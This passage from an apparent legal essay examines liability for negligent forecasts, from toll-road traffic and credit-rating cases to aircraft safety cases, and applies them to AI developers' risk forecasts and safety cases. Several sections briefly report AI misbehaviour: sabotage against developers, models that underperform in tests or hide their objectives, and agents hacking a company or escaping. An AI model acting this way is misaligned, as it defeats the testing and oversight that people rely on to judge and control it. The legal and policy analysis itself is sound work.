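The Airport Link case came closest to a ruling. The failed company's receivers claimed about A$2.2 billion from Arup, and their main expert report was 998 pages long. In *BrisConnections Finance Pty Limited v Arup Pty Limited* (2017), Justice Lee of the Federal Court of Australia identified two questions for the expert witnesses: whether Arup had reasonable grounds for its forecasts, and whether a competent forecaster, acting reasonably, would have produced them.

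Under cross-examination, Arup's former lead forecaster agreed that the model had treated the toll road as cheaper for drivers because they paid electronically. He also agreed that this was "totally and utterly absurd", according to Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over “utterly absurd” traffic forecasts*. Arup settled for an undisclosed sum, which press reports put at more than A$100 million. The receivers reportedly accepted because a full award would have bankrupted Arup's Australian business.

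Raymond Tillman, a traffic consultant whom ENR interviewed, thought a cleverer analyst might have escaped by claiming that only their judgment was flawed. Errors of judgment are part of forecasting, he said, but Arup had used obviously wrong assumptions and methods. This kind of litigation is therefore weaker against a forecaster who reaches the same inflated number through vague professional judgment, because the plaintiff has less to attack.

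No judge is known to have decided whether any of the three tunnel forecasts was negligent. The settlements show that the forecasters thought they faced a serious risk of losing, but not which allegations a court would have accepted. By 2015 AECOM had stopped forecasting traffic for Australian toll-road companies.

### How wrong traffic forecasts usually are

Traffic forecasts are often badly wrong, so a forecast four times too high is less damning than it looks. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), by Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues, compared forecasts with results for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. New rail lines attracted on average about half the passengers forecast. Road forecasts were not inflated on average, but half of them missed by more than 20%. Accuracy had not improved in 30 years.

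Traffic forecasts are less accurate for toll roads than for free ones. In *Error and Optimism Bias in Toll Road Traffic Forecasts* (2009), the consultant Robert Bain studied more than 100 toll roads and found that traffic averaged 77% of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. Clem7's traffic was about 25% of its forecast, two standard deviations below that average. A miss of that size is unusual enough to justify an investigation, though it cannot show which step of the forecast was careless.

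Flyvbjerg attributes the errors partly to sincere optimism and partly to deliberate distortion by people who want a project approved. His remedy for optimism is reference class forecasting, in which the forecaster looks up how similar projects turned out and adjusts the new forecast to reflect those results. Clem7's owners complained that AECOM had omitted a simpler version of this check. Flyvbjerg recommends penalties for distortion, arguing in *Policy and Planning for Large-Infrastructure Projects* (2007) that forecasters who consistently and foreseeably produce deceptive forecasts should face professional sanctions, and occasionally criminal ones.

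The argument for penalties is that the people who commission an inflated forecast often profit from it and rarely suffer the consequences. Johnston similarly wrote that the bidders for Clem7 risked little more than the cost of their bid. The main difficulty is proving deception, because an honest but optimistic forecaster can produce the same number. Flyvbjerg's proposal also requires a pattern of inflated forecasts. A traffic consultancy forecasts for many roads, so a pattern can emerge, and one could emerge for an AI developer too if it published a forecast with every new model.

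### A top rating for a complicated bet

A court did rule on a forecasting method in a case about credit ratings. A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower or financial product is to fail to pay. In 2006 ABN Amro, the bank that had backed the Clem7 bid, invented a product called a constant proportion debt obligation. Thirteen local councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of a version called Rembrandt notes. Standard & Poor's (S&P) had rated the notes AAA, its highest grade.

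People who bought the notes were in effect selling insurance against large companies defaulting on their debts. They earned premiums, but lost money when the market price of such insurance rose above what they had charged. The notes magnified these gains and losses up to 15 times. After a loss, the product could increase its bets up to that limit, and ABN Amro itself compared this to a gambler who doubles the stake after losing. If a note's value fell below 10% of the original investment, it closed and investors got back what remained after fees.

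To rate the notes, S&P simulated thousands of possible market histories. An AAA rating required the notes to fail in fewer than 0.728% of them, or 728 of the 100,000 that ABN Amro generally used in its own tests. The histories varied at random within limits set by the inputs. Justice Jagot goes through these inputs one by one in the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2012).

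| Input | What S&P assumed | What Jagot found |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility (how sharply premiums move) | 15% | The actual average was about 28% |
| Long-run premium level | 0.4% for one year, then 0.8% for nine | Two years at 0.4% would have cost the notes their AAA rating |
| Premium level at the start | 0.36% | It was 0.294% on the day S&P rated the councils' notes |
| Gain from renewing contracts every six months | 7% | Defensible, but S&P never tested a worse case |
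| Cost when an insured company's own rating fell | None | S&P overlooked it |

The volatility figure came from ABN Amro, which gave it to S&P in writing five times. S&P had assumed 35% for another product tied to the same markets. It could easily have calculated the true figure, and Jagot held that any reasonably competent agency would have done so. Without this error, the notes could not rationally have earned an AAA rating. She was equally critical of the long-run premium level, because the only reason she could find for assuming one low year instead of two was that one year produced the desired rating.

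The expert witnesses agreed that a competent agency must test a product under normal conditions and under exceptional but plausible ones, and that agencies could reasonably differ about where those ranges end. Jagot therefore did not have to pick the one correct model. She found that no competent agency could have modeled the product as S&P did.

S&P's staff had decided that volatility should be 25% before they rated the councils' notes, but they treated the notes as a copy of an earlier issue and ran no new simulation. A senior analyst privately called the ratings "analytical bs at its worst". Jagot found that S&P knew it had no reasonable grounds for the rating, so the case involved more than honest carelessness. Her criticism of S&P for not calculating the volatility figure is the better precedent for a sincere but careless forecaster, because S&P had believed what ABN Amro told it.

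The financial crisis began in 2007, premiums rose and stayed high, and the councils got back less than 10% of their money. Jagot could have reached the same view of the method in 2006, because the volatility data already existed.

### Why investors without a contract could recover

Three appeal judges upheld the main findings in *ABN AMRO v Bathurst* in 2014. According to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014), by the appeal S&P accepted that its rating was flawed, but argued that it owed no duty to investors it had never dealt with. S&P publishes tens of thousands of ratings that anyone can read, and it warned that liability would "turn predictions about the future into guarantees".

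The judges answered that S&P had rated a particular product for sale to a particular group, the buyers of Rembrandt notes. Clarke and Edwards (2014), in *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal*, explain that S&P knew the total on sale and the minimum purchase, so it could work out that there would be at most 80 investors. It also knew that they would rely on the rating, which ABN Amro had hired it to provide for that purpose. The councils could not "second-guess" the rating. S&P, ABN Amro and the company that sold the notes to the councils each had to pay a third of the councils' losses.

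S&P's warning about guarantees was overstated, because the judges, like those in the Esso case, required only reasonable care and reasonable grounds. Clarke and Edwards have a stronger objection. They worry that the ruling rewards investors who never assess the risk themselves, and they doubt that an English court would follow it so readily. Investors who cannot understand a product could pay an adviser or buy something else. Chief Justice Lucas used a similar argument when he protected auditors in California. The argument is weaker for AI, because outsiders often lack access to the unreleased models and internal results behind a developer's forecast. European Union law takes a middle course for ratings issued since June 2013. It lets investors who reasonably relied on a rating sue the agency if it broke the rules intentionally or with gross negligence.

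### Ratings in American courts

According to *Liability of credit rating agencies* (De Bruyne, 2016), faulty ratings contributed to the collapse of the US mortgage market. But American investors have found it harder to sue over them. Agencies have argued that the First Amendment protects ratings as opinions on matters of public interest, much as it protects newspaper editorials. In *Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by five pension funds that had lost about $457 million on mortgage-backed investments. The court regarded the ratings as predictive opinions and found that the agencies owed no duty to such a broad group of investors.

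California judges allowed a claim for negligent misrepresentation in *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's* (2014). The pension fund had put $1.3 billion into three investment vehicles that sold only to a limited group of qualified buyers and kept their holdings confidential. The rating agencies knew what was in the vehicles and the buyers did not, so the judges held that the ratings could be more than bare opinions. S&P and Moody's later settled for a total of $255 million. The largest American payment was the $1.375 billion that S&P paid in 2015 to settle a government fraud case.

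In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress excluded credit ratings from the forward-looking statements protected by the 1995 safe harbor. It also let investors suing a rating agency for fraud rely on the agency's knowing or reckless failure to make a reasonable investigation. No similar exception to the safe harbor covers AI developers' forecasts, but Congress could add one, as it did for ratings, without abolishing the safe harbor for everyone else.

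### Checking Larkfield's forecast

These cases suggest that a court would examine a capability forecast's inputs, how the forecasters tested their assumptions, how independent they were, and what they disclosed about uncertainty.

Suppose Larkfield measures dangerous capability on a test where 60 points is the threshold. Its current model scores 40. Larkfield assumes that scores will rise by 1.5 points a month and predicts that its next model will stay below the threshold for 12 months:

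40 + (12 × 1.5) = 58.

A court would first ask where the 1.5 came from. If Larkfield's own records showed that scores had been rising by 2 points a month, then at that rate the model would reach 60 after only ten months. A forecaster who took the lower figure from a colleague's presentation without checking the records would have made the same mistake as S&P. Under Nicholas's approach, the plaintiff would have to prove only that Larkfield had no adequate basis for 1.5, not that 2 was the right figure for the coming year.

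Larkfield should also have tried less favorable assumptions. If a better prompting technique could plausibly add 5 points, the forecast rises to 63, above the threshold. Larkfield could also have checked its past forecasts for error. If they had been too low by an average of 3 points, correcting for that would give 61. AI has fewer comparable cases than toll roads do, so this average deserves less weight, but Larkfield would struggle to explain why it had never checked its record.

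A developer has a harder time being independent than an outside consultant does, because the company making the forecast also profits from the launch. A court would ask whether the forecasters' bonuses depended on the release date and whether managers had asked for a lower number. Hiring an outside evaluator whose fee did not depend on the findings would help Larkfield, provided the evaluator checked the data instead of accepting Larkfield's figures.

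If Larkfield published only the 58, it would invite the complaint that investors made about Clem7, that the forecaster had a less favorable scenario and left it out. To show readers how small the margin was, Larkfield could instead publish the range, name the assumptions that matter most and say how often the model crosses the threshold in its simulations.

Suppose instead that Larkfield knew scores had been rising by 2 points a month but expected a slowdown because it was running short of a particular kind of training data. If its staff recorded and tested that reasoning and disclosed the assumption, they made a professional judgment, and Larkfield would have a good defense even if the model crossed the threshold in month ten.

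## Predictions that something is safe: aircraft, earthquakes and AI safety cases

A mistaken prediction of safety can kill people who never heard of it, whereas an inflated traffic forecast mostly hurts investors who chose to take a risk. Courts recognize a duty of care more readily for injuries than for purely financial losses, and prosecutors may also get involved. But in the cases that followed a fire on a British military aircraft, the crashes of two American-built airliners and an earthquake in an Italian city, courts rarely had to decide whether the safety prediction itself had been careless.

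### The Nimrod's safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in midair. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed onto a pipe hot enough to ignite it, a danger that had existed since engineers modified the plane decades earlier.

The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod a year before. It cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and a team at the ministry did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The ministry's team rated the fire risk from the hot pipe as "tolerable", which amounted to a prediction that the plane could keep flying safely.

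The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) three years after the crash. In its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that destroyed XV230. It deliberately did not tell the ministry how many were unfinished. The ministry's team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them.

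Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the chance of such a fire somewhere in the fleet had been a constant 10% a year, there would still have been about a 4% chance of no fire in 30 years (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The record also included warnings. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil industry, described a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s that had come to seem normal. In 2004 a hot-air pipe had burst on another Nimrod.

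Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with "proper skill, care and attention" would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. In a negligence suit, those findings would come close to establishing breach and causation. An inquiry cannot award damages, but the families also sued the ministry for negligence and breach of the right to life. The ministry admitted liability, so no court had to decide whether Haddon-Cave was right. BBC News' *Families of Nimrod crash victims receive compensation* gives a newspaper's estimate that the payments had reached about £15 million. In one case that went to trial, a jury decided only the amount of damages and awarded a dead soldier's parents £100,000 each, according to the law firm Thompsons Scotland.

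Nobody was prosecuted. Owen reports in *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* that investigators told one family there was no "realistic prospect" of convicting the former head of the ministry's Nimrod team. He had answered "no comment" to every question, and BAE employees had declined to give statements.

The safety case harmed the crew whether or not they had read it, because the ministry relied on it when keeping the plane in service. Someone injured by Larkfield's model would be in a similar position.

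### Boeing's assumption about pilots

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the plane's nose up in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

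Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It predicted in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognize the problem and correct it, so it classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This classification determined how reliable the system had to be. Under guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, a major failure could occur up to once per 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one could occur no more than about once per billion. Boeing's assumption about pilots could therefore loosen the reliability requirement by a factor of up to 10,000.

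Boeing tested the assumption in a flight simulator, but the test was too easy. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, Boeing made the simulated plane's nose drop without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause it. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The Lion Air pilots had to deal with these while MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

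A different crew had flown the same Lion Air plane on its previous flight, with the same fault, and landed safely. Even those pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed. They switched off the automatic trim, turned it back on, and switched it off again when the problem returned.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's guidance, so the NTSB also criticized the guidance for not adequately accounting for the effect of several alarms at once. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from both of the plane's sensors (Shepardson, 2019). It also wrote a new safety assessment, which an expert panel accepted, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

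The main penalties against Boeing were for what it told regulators and investors. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged it with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the MCAS flight-control software, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The offense was concealing how the software worked, not making a poor prediction about pilots. A jury acquitted the only individual charged, and a judge dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

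The SEC came closer to penalizing a careless claim of safety. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing told the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already identified MCAS as a continuing safety problem. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC used provisions that require only negligence under *Aaron*. Boeing also accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight. As with the Nimrod, this left juries to decide only the amount.

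### What the L'Aquila experts were accused of

In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened people in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. On March 31 seven experts and officials met there to assess the danger and advise the public. Six days later a strong earthquake killed 308 people, according to ANSA's *Court rules 7 victims at fault over earthquake deaths* (2024). In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven of negligent homicide and negligent injury and sentenced each to six years in prison. *Victims of the earthquake v. Barberi et al* lists the charges under articles 113, 589 and 590 of the Italian Criminal Code.

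*The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, Scotti's summary of the judge's nearly 1,000 pages of reasons, explains that the judge convicted the experts for assessing the risk badly and reassuring the public. Many scientists protested that Italy had convicted them for failing to predict an earthquake, which the judge accepted nobody could have done. Italian law required the experts' committee to identify risks and help prevent harm. The experts knew the city's seismic history and had an official hazard map from 2004, so the judge thought they could have described the danger without naming a date.

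The minutes recorded a view that a stronger shock in the same series was extremely unlikely. The judge replied that if science cannot predict an earthquake, it cannot predict the absence of one either. This reasoning is persuasive against a claim that an earthquake certainly won't happen, but weaker against a claim that one is unlikely. Most series of small tremors end without a disaster, so an expert could reasonably call a large earthquake unlikely, as long as the public also heard that the risk remained.

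The judge also had to connect the experts' words to particular deaths. Some families had a habit of leaving home after a tremor. He asked how each victim had behaved before the meeting, and whether they had heard its conclusions and then changed that behavior. He excluded some deaths on this basis. One excluded victim, an elderly woman, used to sleep near the door to get out quickly, but her roof collapsed too suddenly for this to have saved her.

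Three appeal judges acquitted six of the defendants in November 2014, calling the reasoning behind the convictions "uncertain and fallacious" (Cartlidge, 2015, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*). They upheld part of the case against the seventh, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, who had said in a television interview that there was "no danger". Nature's *Italian seismologists cleared of manslaughter* reports that the interview was recorded before the meeting but broadcast afterward, so viewers could easily have taken it for the committee's conclusion.

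The judges found that only De Bernardinis's words could be linked to what some of the victims did (The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*). They acquitted him over 16 deaths, convicted him over 13 others and reduced his sentence to two years (Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*). Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals on November 20, 2015 (INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and also upheld his conviction (Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

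Proving reliance remained an obstacle in later suits for damages. In July 2024 an appeals court in L'Aquila rejected claims over the deaths of seven young people. L'Unione Sarda's *L'Aquila earthquake* reports that the judges found no certain evidence that the reassurances had influenced the victims.

The rulings offer limited guidance on AI because Italy punishes ordinary negligence that causes death, while English manslaughter law, for example, requires gross negligence. The committee's members also had public duties that a private developer lacks unless a statute imposes them. Still, Larkfield's managers could learn from De Bernardinis's interview. A chief executive who tells reporters that a new model is "perfectly safe" before the company has finished its safety case gives the public a simple assurance to rely on, without mentioning the 0.1% or its conditions.

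### The forecasts inside an AI safety case

An AI safety case combines several predictions. In the example by Buhl and colleagues, the top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. The supporting "inability argument" is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because it has none of a list of dangerous abilities. The evidence includes capability tests, reports from outsiders hired to attack the model, and consultations with experts about which abilities belong on the list. The developer also extrapolates past trends to estimate how much better the model will perform as users find new ways to use it.

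Buhl and colleagues expect developers to need other arguments once models become more dangerous. A developer could argue that its safeguards will stop people from misusing the model, or that the model itself will not use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to establish such claims reliably for future systems.

Larkfield's top-level claim is that there is a 0.1% yearly chance that its model causes a loss above $1 billion. Suppose it considers only criminals who try to use the model for large cyberattacks. It expects 20 serious attempts a year, thinks 1% will get past its safeguards, and estimates that 0.5% of those will cause a loss that large:

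20 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Each number is a forecast, and the calculation also assumes that Larkfield's next model will not change the picture during the year.

| What Larkfield has to forecast | Its assumption | How it could be wrong | Closest past mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| How users will behave | 20 serious attempts a year | Criminals automate their attempts | Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react |
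| Whether tests drew out the model's full ability | 0.5% of attempts that get through cause a huge loss | Testers missed a technique that criminals find | Boeing's simulator test without the faulty sensor |
| How long safeguards will hold | They block 99% of attempts all year | Someone publishes a way around them | The belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had been safe so far |
| When the next model will cross the threshold | Not for 12 months | Progress speeds up | The view that L'Aquila's tremors would not get stronger |

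Suppose someone publishes a way around Larkfield's safeguards after three months, and the safeguards block only 80% of attempts for the rest of the year. The average share of attempts that get through over the year rises from 1% to about 15%, and the chance of a billion-dollar loss rises to about 1.5%. If testers also missed a technique that makes such a loss four times as likely once an attempt gets through, that chance rises to about 6%. Together, the two mistakes make the risk about 60 times what Larkfield published.

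The second mistake is probably the hardest for an outsider to find. The safety margin that Buhl and colleagues add for a year of improvement covers progress the developer expects, but it doesn't help if the original test was too easy, because the developer adds it to the wrong starting point. A model might also perform worse in tests than it could, a danger related to Anthropic's warning to investors about models that conceal their objectives.

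### Published risk reports

Anthropic published a report of this kind in October 2025, on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its developers' intentions in ways that could lead to catastrophe. The company judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and also that the model could not carry out complex sabotage without being caught. The argument about ability applied only to Claude Opus 4 and would be weaker for more capable later models.

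Anthropic did not put a number on "very low", so nobody could later calculate whether it had been right. A court could still examine whether the tests supported the conclusion, as it could with Larkfield's 0.1%. Larkfield's figure would be easier to attack because a plaintiff's expert could see and challenge each of its three inputs.

Developers sometimes publish forecasts that are easier to check. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it wrote that its next model had a substantial chance of needing stricter safeguards. Three months later it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed them, so the release did not show whether the forecast was right.

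A clearer example of a statement that went out of date is Anthropic's August 2026 claim that its AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that the company was only 1.5% below that threshold, and in November Anthropic announced that it had reached it.

A reader who relied on the August statement in November would have been using an outdated safety claim, though the statement was not necessarily careless. Because the margin was so small, a careful developer would have told readers how soon the finding might become outdated. Boeing also reassessed MCAS after deciding in 2016 to extend it to slower flight, but kept the "major" classification after new simulator tests.

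### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI developer has much less experience to draw on than the Nimrod's operators had. Larkfield can learn almost nothing about its yearly risk from one year without a disaster, and it will have replaced the model long before it could build a 30-year record. Its record might even mislead the company, as the Nimrod's misled its operators, if staff come to treat small incidents as normal.

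Past failure rates are also a poorer guide to the future for an AI developer than for an aircraft manufacturer. Aircraft faults such as fuel leaks are accidental, but criminals will look for an AI model's weakest safeguard and share what they find.

Aviation also has detailed standards for proving that a system is safe. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software that requires documentation throughout development and lets regulators audit the work. After the Nimrod crash, Britain created a regulator for military aviation, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which has since published a manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*. Buhl and colleagues describe methods for AI safety cases as still at an early stage.

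The lack of an established standard makes it harder for an injured person to prove that a developer fell below accepted practice, but it also prevents the developer from defending itself by showing that it met one. Even following common practice may not protect a developer. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm. Few tugs carried working radio receivers at the time, but the court still found the owners at fault because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer that skipped an inexpensive test could lose for the same reason, even if its competitors had skipped it too.

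The FAA had to certify the 737 MAX before airlines could fly it, but no US agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. China requires a security assessment and registration before companies offer chatbots to the public, though the rules focus largely on what the chatbots say. In most places, developers check their own safety claims or hire evaluators to check them. A regulator can miss an error, as the FAA did when it accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots, but Boeing could at least point out that the assumption was consistent with official guidance. If Larkfield assumes that criminals will make only 20 serious attempts a year, it has to justify the number itself.

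Without an outside standard, a court might look to the developer's own rules. Haddon-Cave criticized the ministry's Nimrod team for failing to follow its own safety management plan. If Larkfield promised to let outsiders attack every new model for a month before release but gave them three days, a plaintiff could use the broken promise as evidence that even Larkfield thought three days was too short.

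## Injury claims: when a developer's own forecast shows the harm was foreseeable

Strangers injured by Larkfield's model would sue over the decision to release it and use the safety case as evidence. Even an accurate forecast can hurt the developer, because predicting a danger and releasing the model anyway helps prove that the harm was foreseeable. A developer that predicted no danger may still be liable if a court decides that a careful developer would have foreseen it.

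### What a prediction can prove

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated that kind of harm. A company usually isn't liable for a kind of harm that nobody could have anticipated, but the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the company foresaw the exact sequence of events. If Larkfield expected criminals to attack payment systems with its model, it would gain little by arguing that they used an unexpected method.

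Plaintiffs can usually put a developer's own forecasts before a jury. American courts generally exclude hearsay, but a company cannot use that rule to keep out its own statements. Courts also refuse to treat repairs after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies will not be afraid to make them, but that rule does not cover a risk analysis from before the accident.

A specific forecast is better evidence that a harm was foreseeable than a vague one. Amodei's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity would hardly help someone whose files an Anthropic agent had deleted. His September warning about a botnet would help a victim of one much more, because he described how the damage would happen and how large it might be. The same warning could count against his competitors, since a court asks what a reasonable developer would have known. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect warnings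 from AI companies and outside experts to support a finding that serious misuse is foreseeable.

Outsiders can also put a developer on notice. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that the company's failure to ensure safety posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" to their states. If another OpenAI model escaped and damaged a state's computers, the company could not easily argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). According to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, the state alleges that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while assuring users that the product was safe.

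### When a prediction creates a duty to warn

In 1969 a student at the University of California told his therapist that he was going to kill a young woman. The therapist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He judged the student dangerous and asked the campus police to detain him. The police soon let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's highest court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty also applies to a therapist who should have reached that conclusion under the standards of the profession.

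Psychiatrists objected that nobody can reliably predict violence. The judges replied that they expected only reasonable skill from therapists, and that the therapists in this case had predicted the violence.

The duty to warn in *Tarasoff* depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI denies that it had any duty to warn before the Florida State University shooting. Larkfield's forecast of 20 serious criminal attempts a year doesn't identify the criminals or their victims, so Larkfield would have no particular person to warn. Larkfield would be closer to the therapist's position if its staff flagged a conversation in which a user named a target.

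Manufacturers have a duty to warn users about dangers they should have discovered, as well as those they knew about. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to test their products and keep up with the research. Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product.

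If courts decide that a developer had a duty to guard against harm it forecast, publishing general warnings may not satisfy that duty. A hospital cannot work out from an essay about botnets which of its systems to disconnect. A warning also does not normally excuse a developer that could reasonably have built a safeguard, especially when the victim never used the model.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from an accident in New York Harbor. In January 1944 a barge broke loose while its attendant was ashore, and it sank with a cargo of flour. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand asked whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if

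B < P × L.

Larkfield's safety case supplies two of these numbers. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss gives

0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million a year.

Suppose a monitoring system that would prevent the loss costs $10 million a year. On Larkfield's own forecast, the company can reasonably do without it. If a careful forecast would have been 5%, the result is

0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million a year,

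and Larkfield was careless to omit a safeguard that cost a fifth as much. The break-even probability is 1%. If the system would prevent only half of such losses, the comparison is between $10 million and $25 million, and Larkfield is still at fault.

A court would use the probability a reasonable forecaster would have reached, so Larkfield cannot lower the standard of care by sincerely believing an estimate that is too low. Its error matters only because it led to a bad decision. If the system had cost $100 million a year, Larkfield could reasonably have omitted it at either probability.

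The same reasoning applies to the work that goes into a forecast. Suppose a test costing $200,000 has a 10% chance of revealing that the true probability of harm is 5%. If it does, Larkfield can spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million, a net saving of $40 million. The test is therefore worth about $4 million before anyone knows the result, 20 times its cost, so skipping it would be careless.

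The burden of a precaution can include its cost to other people. If the monitoring system also blocked security researchers from work worth $60 million a year, the total burden would be $70 million, and Larkfield could reasonably omit the system even at 5%. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence to strict liability partly for this reason. He fears that a developer that paid for every injury but received only part of its models' public benefit would restrict useful abilities too much.

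Juries seldom see the Hand formula. Judges usually just ask them whether the company took reasonable care, and many of the harms they consider have no agreed monetary value. But most defendants never estimate the chance of an accident, and a developer that publishes an estimate gives the plaintiff's lawyer a figure to argue from.

### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

Larkfield might answer that none of its competitors had built the monitoring system either. Hand dealt with this defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tugboat case that Kierans and colleagues cite. In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale came up off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The government had broadcast a forecast of strong winds. Other tugs picked it up and took shelter, but these two had no working radio receivers.

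Only one tug company supplied its crews with receivers, so the owners had followed the custom of their trade. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable but still held the owners liable, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

The tug owners failed to equip their crews to hear someone else's forecast, rather than making a bad one themselves. An AI developer would do something similar if it ignored published methods for getting around safeguards like its own, or turned away outside evaluators who offered to test its model cheaply. A jury could find this careless even if the developer's lawyers argued that it was normal in the industry.

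### Punitive damages

Punitive damages punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. To win them in California, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, a senior manager must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. Internal forecasts matter here because they show what managers knew.

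In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and there was evidence that improvements costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank much safer. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who suffered severe burns, and the trial judge reduced this to $3.5 million.

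If Larkfield's analysts told its managers that the probability was 5%, and the managers refused to spend $10 million on the monitoring system, their case would resemble Ford's. If the managers sincerely believed the probability was 0.1%, they might be negligent, but they did not consciously disregard the danger. Managers who took the 5% estimate seriously and paid for the monitoring system should not face punitive damages, though some experiments suggest that jurors punish companies for having weighed the risk.

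### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four nonprofits are trying to use executives' predictions to stop AI development before a catastrophe occurs. On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* in San Francisco Superior Court. The other defendants are Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two companies in SpaceX's AI division. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the complaint for the nonprofits.

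The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law rather than negligence. The law prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and private plaintiffs can use it to get an injunction but not damages. They must have lost money or property themselves. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the nonprofits say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work, possibly to meet this requirement. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can meet it this way.

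Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
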